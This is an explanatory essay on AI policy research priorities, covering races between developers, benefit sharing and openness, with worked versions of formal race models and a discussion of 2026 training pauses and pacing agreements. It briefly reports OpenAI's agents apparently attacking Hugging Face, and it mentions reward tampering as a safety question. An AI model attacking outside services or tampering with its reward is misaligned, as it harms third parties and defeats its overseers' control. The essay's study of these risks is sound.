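# Research priorities in AI policy: arms races, the sharing of benefits and the openness of AI research

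## What AI policy research asks and how its questions were chosen

AI policy is the study and practice of how societies make decisions about artificial intelligence, including the decisions of governments, firms, laboratories, standards bodies and courts. A typical question is who should pay when a driverless car injures a pedestrian. AI strategy is the part of AI policy research that deals with the largest choices, such as whether it would be better for few or many actors to control advanced AI. Technical safety research is a separate field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend and tests whether they do. A safety researcher might ask how to ensure that a system that learns from rewards does its job instead of tampering with the reward signal.

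The definitions of policy and strategy come from Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, which 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, published in 2017. Brundage was then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). He named three questions that policy researchers still work on: how to avoid a dangerous arms race to develop powerful AI, how to spread the benefits of advanced AI widely, and how open AI research should be. He also claimed that such questions were urgent and that too few people worked on them. Those claims are now nine years old, and he offered little evidence for either.

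### Where the three questions came from

Brundage explained his worry about races to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (2017). He said technical researchers had begun to make progress on safer systems, but people had paid less attention to what would make a company use the results. If a safety measure reduces a system's performance, a company that fears a rival has a reason to skimp on it. He pointed to a mathematical model of this situation that Stuart Armstrong and two co-authors had published through FHI in 2013. He thought reality might be less stark than the model, which explored only one set of assumptions.

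The Asilomar principles, which came out of a conference of AI researchers in California in early 2017, included the sharing of AI's benefits. Brundage summarized the consensus there as the view that AI should benefit society as a whole rather than a small number of people. He conceded that a gap remained between such principles and practical action.

The argument over openness grew after the founders of OpenAI announced the laboratory in 2015. Victoria Krakovna's post for the Future of Life Institute, *Clopen AI* (2016), describes the split. Some people feared that a single company would build general AI and choose its values for everyone. Others feared information hazards (true information whose spread does harm) and the misuse that might follow if anyone could copy such a system. Krakovna thought both extremes were bad and denied that openness runs along a single scale. Brundage also distinguished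 between kinds of openness, such as publishing papers, releasing source code and working with academics, and thought the right choice may change as an organisation gets closer to powerful systems. He wanted principles soon because an organisation that is open today without having said when and why may have implicitly committed itself to kinds of openness it will later regret.

The three questions came out of a conversation that a fairly small group of people had been having for a few years. Brundage offered them as examples and did not rank them. His concrete research questions cover what capabilities AI might develop, computer security, autonomous weapons and the safe deployment of very general systems. He discusses competition between developers under deployment, and an appendix covers openness, but the sharing of benefits has no section. The guide also contains a short interview with Nick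 Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research. The three questions he most wanted answered were how to deploy AI safely, how companies and governments should respond to the most plausible scenarios for advanced AI, and which milestones would show that advanced AI was near. Only the first overlaps much with Brundage's three. For anyone choosing a research topic, Brundage's list is a shortlist from somebody close to the subject, made without comparing the alternatives.

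### The claims about neglect and urgency

Brundage wrote that the number of technical safety researchers had grown dramatically, and that policy, which he considered equally important, had become relatively more neglected. He gave no count for either field. His only figure is an estimate that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems, while a larger and faster-growing body of work dealt with matters like driverless cars and drones. This estimate compares areas within AI policy, so it doesn't show whether policy had become more neglected relative to technical safety research.

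He put the point differently to Wiblin, saying that policy was about where technical safety had been a few years earlier, with a decent account of the problem but no clear models or case studies to follow. A field can be immature in this way because few people work on it or because its questions are hard to pose, and adding people helps less in the second case. These claims also come from a careers guide whose purpose was to recruit.

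Brundage gave three reasons for urgency. Solutions could take a long time to implement. Some questions are easier to handle while AI is less advanced and fewer people have fixed views or interests to defend. Nobody knows when particular capabilities will arrive, so nobody can rule out a sudden advance.

Slow implementation and uncertain timing matter most in combination. The answer to a policy question comes too late if finding it and putting it in force takes longer than the time left before the world needs it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this work takes six years and a forecaster's best guess is that the answer will be needed in fifteen. That leaves nine years to spare. But if the same forecaster gives a 20% chance that the answer will be needed in under six years, work starting today has a one-in-five chance of finishing too late, and a planner who looks only at the best guess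 will overlook that risk. How urgent a question is therefore depends on how long its answer takes to put in force and how widely the forecasts spread, neither of which Brundage quantified.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who worked at the same institute, suggested in *AI Governance* (2018) how views might become fixed. Nobody yet knows who will own the wealth that advanced AI may create. People also care less about money in the distant future, and they value extra money less as they get richer. A broad commitment to share the wealth may therefore be possible now, but the winners will have a reason to refuse once they know who they are.

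Brundage himself made part of the case against acting early. Someone who tells governments that AI will give them a strategic advantage, and says too little about cooperation, could help to start the race. Sensational or shoddy analysis could also discredit the field. Matthijs Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI governance* (2023), describes how lawyers turned to weather modification and deep seabed mining when both technologies were much further off than they supposed. Under the "locking-in" of insufficient institutions, it also lists bodies that states have created, such as the United Nations Forum on Forests, whose mandates may leave them little capacity to make or carry out policy. Early mistakes also become difficult to reverse, so the fact that little is settled yet favours early action only where somebody has a reasonably good answer to offer.

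### The control problem and the political problem

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed FHI, gave the usual argument for why AI needs a separate policy field even if technical researchers make it safe. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016) distinguishes two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people or institutions who hold such AI use it for the common good. He called the political problem the "governance problem" in the title of his January 2017 slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*.

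Even if technical researchers succeed completely and every AI system does exactly what its owner wants, the outcome depends on who the owners are. A ruler could use such systems to find and silence opponents. Dafoe notes that dictators have historically needed the consent of military officers to repress a population, and that autonomous weapons could remove this check. On that account, solving the control problem can make the political problem worse, because rulers would no longer depend on subordinates who might refuse.

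Brundage gives a milder example, in which a user asks a system to make money. The system's aims match the user's, but it breaks the law in a way nobody foresaw during development. Whether this counts as a failure of control depends on whose intentions one has in mind, since the user may have no complaint while the people on the other side of the transaction do.

Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk from AI: totalitarian rule that AI makes very hard to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems that do not share human values, and a slow erosion of values as every actor gives up what it cares about to keep up with competitors. Better technical control bears directly on the risk from superhuman systems, but the other three can arise even when machines work as their owners wish.

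The two problems also affect each other, so the division of labour is less tidy than the definitions suggest. Brundage told Wiblin that safety measures requiring little sacrifice would make agreements between developers easier, and that good agreements would let developers adopt measures requiring more. Dafoe went further and called the right institutions "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks he lists. It is easier to defend the claim that they are necessary than the claim that they are sufficient, because an institution can make developers wait for a solution to the control problem but cannot guarantee that anybody will find one. Until somebody does, the institution has to keep holding the technology back.

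### How later agendas sorted the questions

Bostrom and two colleagues had already begun trying to put the policy questions in order. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) asked which considerations deserve extra weight in policy if machines come to far surpass people. Their list includes both safety and universal benefit. Brundage thought their work useful but said that it stayed at the level of principles.

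Dafoe's 2018 agenda was the first of the later agendas to set out the questions in detail, under the name "AI governance". He divided the field into three clusters, which he explained by comparison with building a city. Research on the technical landscape examines what is possible, as an engineer would check the strength and price of steel. Research on AI politics examines what the groups involved want and how they might harm one another, as one might study a city's developers, residents and businesses. Research on ideal governance works out what those groups would agree to if they could cooperate, which corresponds to the city's master plan.

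Dafoe puts both races and openness under politics, in neighbouring parts of a chapter on international security, and he connects them. If a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, he reasons, then the leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading. The answer on openness therefore depends on whether close races are more dangerous, which he says needs research. The sharing of benefits appears in several parts of his agenda: domestic inequality, the world economy and ideal governance, which he calls the least developed cluster. He declines to say which questions should come first. He writes that researchers should weigh importance, tractability and neglect, and then pick a question that strongly interests them.

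Five years later, Maas sorted the literature by whether it clarifies the problem, identifies options or recommends a policy. Work on arms races falls in the first group, along with papers that dispute whether "arms race" is the right description at all. Benefit sharing and openness appear mostly among the options. Companies could adopt a windfall clause, an advance promise to give away a share of their profits if those profits become extremely large, or agree on norms for publishing research and releasing models. International bodies could set up ways to share benefits. Maas found more organised literature on the nature of the problem than on concrete proposals, though he estimated that he had covered at most 70% of the field.

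Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, grouped about 400 research questions under four scenarios. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent two decades mainly on technical safety and began to move towards policy in 2023. In the scenario they favour, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development (an "Off Switch") and eventually use them in a worldwide halt. In the other three, the United States races to build advanced AI in a national project, governments leave companies largely alone, or states slow one another's projects by threatening sabotage.

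Many of their questions concern monitoring computing power and enforcing agreements, because a halt would require both. They treat benefit sharing as something that might persuade states to give up sabotage for a treaty, and the open release of very capable models as a danger, since it could help malicious actors make biological weapons. These choices follow from the premise that the present course probably ends in human extinction, and the risk ratings they attach to each scenario are their own judgement. Somebody who doubts the premise, or who thinks a halt is politically impossible, can still use the list but would weight its questions very differently.

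| Agenda | Sorts questions by | Races | Sharing benefits | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage, 2017 | Example | Under safe deployment | Named, with no section of its own | Appendix |
| Dafoe, 2018 | Subject | Politics: international security | Politics (inequality, world economy) and ideal governance | Politics: international security |
| Maas, 2023 | What the research does | Clarifying the problem | Options for companies and international bodies | Options for companies and scientists |
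| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | Scenario | National project; companies left alone | A route to agreement between states | A danger where companies are left alone |

Openness has since become the subject of its own research agendas, most of which concern open weights, the trained parameters of a model that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats openness largely as an engineering problem and asks which safeguards still work once the weights are public. It also says that it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) includes safeguards among its priorities, but also asks who can take part in building open systems, who pays for them and whether governments should provide the computing power. The *Frontier Open-Weight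 AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists benefit sharing and the diffusion of power among the advantages of open weights. Together with Dafoe's argument for closing research in a race, this means that the questions of arms races, benefit sharing and openness cannot be answered separately, because publishing a model may both spread the gains and tighten the race.

Brundage also distinguished short-term policy, such as liability for driverless cars, from long-term policy, which concerns problems that arise mainly with far more advanced AI. He relied on a common view that human-level AI was unlikely very soon. He warned that the distinction was not sharp, and it has since become less clear. In 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, which Maas counts among the rules that will affect advanced systems. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher wrote that many experts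 expected AI to exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks within a few years. Brundage had treated openness as a question of strategy, but by 2026 it had become a matter of risk management for companies that put frontier open-weight models into their own products.

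## Testing whether a race makes AI more dangerous

Brundage's worry about races drew on a mathematical model, and Dafoe's view of openness depended on whether close races are more dangerous than lopsided ones. The model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). It is short enough to work through by hand, which is the easiest way to see which results depend on competition and which depend on how the paper sets up the problem.

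### The 2013 model

Suppose that n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which covers everything that helps it win apart from skipping precautions. c is random and equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down at a fixed rate. The team with the highest score wins.

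After that, only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much worse the team finds a rival's success than its own. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

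The maximum capability, µ, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If µ is 0.1, the most capable team has a natural advantage of at most 0.1 points, so risk-taking decides the race. If µ is 10, risk-taking rarely changes the result.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium in three cases, which differ in what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

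**No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The authors thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ.
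- In the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, by ε. The expected cost is ε/n.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en. When µ is en or more, teams take every precaution and the risk is zero.

For two teams with full enmity (n = 2, e = 1) and µ = 1.5, the formula gives s = 0.75 and a 25% risk. If both teams started at full safety, either could give up 0.01 of it, gain about 0.0067 in expected value and lose only 0.005. At s = 0.75, the gain falls to 0.005, which equals the loss, so neither team benefits from cutting safety further.

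**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. An able team can take precautions and still probably win, but a weak team has little chance unless it takes fewer. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses safety s = c/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. In the example this is c/2. The stronger of the two teams has an average capability of 1, so the winner's average safety is 0.5 and the risk is 50%. In general the risk is 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

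With **public information**, every team knows every team's capability, and safety depends on the gap ∆ between the best team and the second best. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by dropping its own safety just below s − ∆. Overtaking gives the second team a payoff of about s − ∆, the probability that its AI works, while letting the leader win gives it s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is above ∆/e, so the leader chooses ∆/e, or full safety if the gap is larger than e. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%, even though both teams know which is ahead. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk in the example is about 52%. In general, the average risk is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. Otherwise it is the same expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

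The formulas give these risks for a few other settings:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Lower enmity (e) always reduces the risk, and so does a technology in which skill matters more than risk-taking (a higher µ). More teams usually increase the risk, but they reduce it under private information when µ is high, because the weak teams that take risks are unlikely to win in a large field. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

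The paper is best known for its claim that information makes the race more dangerous. In every setting, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether private or public information is safer depends on µ and the level of enmity. At µ = 1.5, halving the enmity makes public information slightly safer than private. At µ = 4, public information is much more dangerous at either level of enmity. This is because one rival close behind the leader is enough to produce a reckless winner under public information, while under private information every team must be weak, which quickly becomes very rare as µ grows.

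The model cannot test whether racing causes danger, because the answer is built into its assumptions. In the model, precautions work completely if a team takes them all, and a team's only reason to skip them is that they slow it down. A single team with no rival would therefore take every precaution and face no risk. If nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, a developer with no competitors is in danger too, and the zeros in the table are far too optimistic. Teams in the model also cannot drop out, wait, or respond to an early accident. The percentages are useful for comparing one kind of race with another, but they aren't forecasts.

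### Races with luck and with risky losers

Two of these assumptions look especially doubtful. The first is that the team with the best score always wins, even though research involves luck. The second is that only the winner can cause a disaster, even though a losing team may have a serious accident during the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2023) relaxes both assumptions for a race between two states.

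In this model, a better score raises a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing it. If the scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability e^(mk₁)/(e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)), where e is the mathematical constant, not enmity. The number m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the results approach the 2013 results for two teams.

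Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners helps little when the result is mostly luck. This has been proved for the cases of no information and private information. For public information, the proof shows only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than an extremely random one. In simulations of the public-information case, risk climbs steeply with decisiveness, m, then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

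Decisiveness also determines whether public or private information is more dangerous. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information is more dangerous than private when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. When luck matters more, two closely matched states that can see each other have much less to gain from cutting corners, and both quickly become more careful. Under private information, weak states keep taking risks, and some win by luck. The 2013 paper's warning about information is therefore a result about decisive races. Even in those races, the difference can be tiny. With the same enmity and µ, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% under both kinds of information if the best score always wins.

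The risk is higher when losers can cause disasters too. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the winner's precautions a weight between one half and one in the overall level of safety, and the loser's precautions the rest. Equal weights raise the risk in the first example above, with no information and the best score always winning, from 25% to 62.5%. Once its rival has won, a state with full enmity would be no worse off after a disaster, so it ignores how its own precautions would improve safety in that case. Losers also tend to be less careful than winners, so risk rises in all three information cases. In a decisive race where both sides' precautions count about equally, the risk can come close to its maximum even when enmity is low. When applying the model to AI, this matters more than the refinement about luck, because laboratories run powerful systems internally long before anybody can say who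 has won.

The paper illustrates its results with historical examples. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built rapidly. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The paper interprets this as a race under private information in which one side wrongly thought itself weak. The Soviet launch of Sputnik showed everyone that the two countries were close, and the Americans hurried a satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons secretly and set off no race. The paper also uses the atomic bomb project as an example of decisiveness rising over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the path was much clearer, and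 the project later went ahead with its first test although Edward Teller had feared that a reaction might ignite the atmosphere.

These cases fit the model but can't confirm it, because the authors chose them and "risk" means something different in each: the size of an arsenal, the haste of a launch, the threat of diplomatic isolation. None of these measures the probability of an accident. The authors also mention in a note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent, so evidently people don't always need a rival to rush.

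### Whether a lead buys safety

The best-known case for racing is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China could still get there first. He also argues that being ahead would help with safety, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". With a lead of a year or two, rather than a month or two, the leader could use some of that time to make its systems safe and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

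American officials have put more weight on security. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan titled *Winning the race*. Neither the commission's proposal nor the action plan commits the United States to the safety half of Aschenbrenner's plan.

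The 2013 model partly supports him. Under public information the leader's safety is ∆/e, so a bigger lead leads to more precautions. But the model supports having a lead, which is different from racing for one. Teams are assigned their capability at random, and afterwards a team can improve its position only by giving up safety, which its rival can do as well. A real country can also spend more money or stop others from copying its work. Whether that helps depends on how the follower responds. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents another formal model of technology races, finds that a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a model by Stafford and co-authors in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Most people who favour a race believe that enmity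 with China is high, and that is when a lead adds the least safety.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) challenge the case for racing by granting its two assumptions and asking what else must follow from them. The assumptions are that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and act rationally to survive.

One consequence is a danger of war. A nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to sabotage or bomb the other side's data centres before the project is finished. It may not need to attack if it can steal the work instead, but the theft would eliminate the leader's lead. A rival might also hold back because it still thinks it can win, but that requires a close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety work. Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lead long enough for that work and a rival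 that does not cut the lead short.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general. They argue that superintelligence could overwhelm every other military only if AI improved extremely fast, since slow progress would let other states keep up or intervene. Such fast progress would also leave the least time to develop methods of control. The third danger is that whoever held such a system could dominate fellow citizens as easily as foreigners, so a race justified as a defense of democracy might end democracy in the winner's own country.

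They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if one reads the column player's payoff first.)

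With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is a better than one-in-nine chance that the other will too. In another example from the same paper, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it abstains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build the system, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. On those figures, it would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint. Both examples are trust dilemmas, but they require such different levels of trust that calling the situation a trust dilemma settles little without defensible estimates of the payoffs and risks. A government that thought it could win alone, control the result and survive any attack would prefer that outcome to mutual restraint, and would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

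In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) similarly argue from a mathematical model that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Verifying such an agreement is a separate problem.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also name three dangers, though not quite the same ones: the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might fail, and it is hard to imagine a government risking nuclear war over what looks like harmless computing. They think an attack becomes more likely if AI systems are visibly improving themselves very fast. That seems right to me about how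 governments behave, and it makes preventive war more of a danger at the end of a race than at the beginning.

Their reply to Aschenbrenner is simpler and is a stronger objection to actual policy. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would do so, since it seeks "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims. They also quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, on the Cold War reasoning that it was better to be dead than red. In the 2013 model, that preference corresponds to an enmity above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues left out.

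None of this refutes the main worry behind the argument for racing, that a less careful state might build the system first. If that state is certain to continue, restraint by everyone else only lets it win. The case against racing is strongest when the rival has not yet decided whether to race.

### Whether China is racing

Katzke and Futerman think China may be able to run a competitive superintelligence project, and Aschenbrenner insists that it can still compete. Its intentions are harder to establish. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, at least publicly, and that neither China nor the US has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed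 and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues suggest that some of these actors believe the story, while technology companies also have a commercial interest in promoting it.

This is decent evidence that China has not announced a race, but weaker evidence that it isn't running one. A government with a secret programme would also say nothing, and the paper relies largely on public behaviour and other analysts' interpretations. It also cites a news report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. American conduct is no clearer. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and has allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange in an all-out race.

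Some of the disagreement is about what counts as racing. China and the United States compete in AI products, chips and military uses. Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024 that the dominant American aim was a general technological advantage over China, which need not include a race to build superintelligence. People often cite evidence of the broader competition as proof of a race to superintelligence, but it isn't enough to show that.

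A mistaken belief that a rival is racing can start a real race, as the missile build-up of the late 1950s suggests. Rendall and colleagues mainly fear that, if China is not racing, an American crash programme might persuade it to begin. If China is already racing, the United States would lose time by holding back unless China did the same. Finding out how Chinese officials and laboratories weigh superintelligence would therefore do more to settle the policy question than another model with invented payoffs.

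### What companies did in 2026

Companies have faced the same choice on a smaller scale. Until February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety measures. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. The company's reasoning resembles that of the 2013 model. The policy argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

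Developers rarely say so openly that competition weakened a safety promise. But the statement is the company's own account of its motives, and blaming rivals is more comfortable than giving other explanations. Anthropic also cited a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reported. Weakening a promise also doesn't necessarily weaken the safeguards already in place. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, notes that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. It turned some stricter ones, including a high standard of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also added regular risk reports and a promise to match competitors' safeguards where these work better and cost about the same. That last promise runs against the usual logic of a race, since one company's better safeguards can lead another to strengthen its own. Anthropic had revised the policy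 four more times by July, according to its changelog.

Then both leading American developers paused some of their training. OpenAI had discovered in July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release, and had delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training again, more broadly, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

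A company that had just given up its promise to pause still paused, at least in part, and so did a rival with strong commercial reasons to continue. This counts against the cruder view, which Semafor attributes to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. It is much weaker evidence against the formal models, in which teams take some precautions except in the most extreme races. A developer may lose very little of its lead by stopping for a few weeks, and the two companies stopped at around the same time, so each lost less ground. Nobody outside the companies knows whether either would have stopped for six months while the other kept training.

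OpenAI had also just had a serious incident. In the 2013 model, a team chooses its level of safety once and learns nothing more until its AI works or fails, whereas a real developer gets warnings along the way. An attack by a developer's own agents also causes it legal and commercial trouble, no matter who is ahead in the race. The pauses may show that companies react to harm they can see. That would be reassuring about small accidents, but it would not help with a disaster that happens without a smaller accident first.

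A proper test would track developers' precautions as the gap between them changes. In models of the race, a leader takes more care as its lead grows, and closely matched rivals who can observe each other take less. Researchers could compare how long companies test their AI systems before release, how often they delay, and which precautions they skip when a competitor is a month behind and when it is a year behind. They would have to separate the effect of competition from that of the systems' growing danger, which gives every company a reason to test for longer even as the race tightens.

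## Working out how a race could be slowed or avoided

In 2018, Dafoe devoted a section to how to avoid or end a race, and people have since suggested many answers. The race models offer a way to compare them. A proposal can reduce the number of teams, make them mind less if another team succeeds, change what they know about each other, or reduce what a team gains by skipping precautions. Several proposals improve one of these factors and worsen another.

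### Merging the projects

The most direct way to end a race is for the teams to merge. In the 2013 model, with full enmity and a maximum capability of 1.5, going from five teams to two cuts the risk of disaster from 70% to 25% if nobody knows any team's capability, and from 75% to about 52% if everybody does. Merging may also lower enmity, since a partner that owns part of the winning project loses less when another's work succeeds.

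OpenAI made a conditional promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI itself would judge the rival's values and chances, and it would have a strong incentive to judge them harshly, because it stands to lose billions if it stops competing.

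A more modest version is a coalition in which the leading country and its allies pool their chips and staff to get far enough ahead that they can be cautious. This leaves at least one rival outside. If China responds by merging its own projects, the race would be between two large teams that may be no further apart than before and probably trust each other less.

The partners in a merger also have to check that nobody has kept a second team at home. They need to know where each member's chips are and what its best researchers are doing, so a merger across borders requires much the same inspections as a treaty. They also have to agree on the order of the steps. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs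 banned first, and the two never agreed. An AI merger could lead to the same dispute, because a leader that has handed over its model's weights cannot take them back.

A successful merger would remove the rivals who might have restrained the winner. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research institute Forethought, tentatively argues against centralisation, mainly because a single project would make it easier for a few people to seize power. A government that controls the only project can also use it against its own citizens, who could no longer buy from, work for or leak to a competitor.

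Defenders of a merger can answer that a race may also end with a single winner, and that nobody will have written rules for that winner in advance. The founders of a joint project could require several governments to approve each large training run, and could give courts and legislatures access to the project's records. Such rules matter only if they remain in force after one member becomes able to ignore them.

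The disagreement over merging projects is about how fast AI will improve near the end of the race. If the first project to reach some threshold would leave all others behind within weeks, a merger would not destroy a balance of power, because there would not have been one. But a merger would give up something valuable if several projects would otherwise have stayed close together for years. Nobody knows which is true, so it seems better to prefer proposals that don't depend entirely on one answer.

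### Agreeing on a pace among firms

Firms can stay separate and agree to go more slowly. This reduces the reward for haste, because a firm that finishes early must wait anyway, but it does not change the number of firms or how much they dislike each other.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026. A month later, after the first pauses in training, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. In the same article, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, he added that the AI companies had no formal agreement to do this. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry.

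On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction of his proposals.

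Embedded evaluators would make it possible to check whether companies are keeping an agreement to slow down. Competitors see only the models a company releases, but much of the danger comes from models it uses internally. An evaluator with an employee's access can see whether a training run has started and whether staff followed the company's own safety rules. But evaluators who depend on the company for access may hesitate to report its violations, and they can't tell whether a firm without evaluators has gone ahead.

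Competition law is another difficulty, because an agreement among competitors to delay a better product looks a lot like an agreement to restrict supply. Within a week of the essay, Loupia (2026) reported in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that American specialists feared a collective slowdown might be an illegal pact. A lawsuit followed days later. According to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), it claims that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. Anybody can file a suit, so this one is little guide to how a court would rule, but the threat is enough to make company lawyers nervous about putting a schedule in writing. By November, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) were advising laboratories in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

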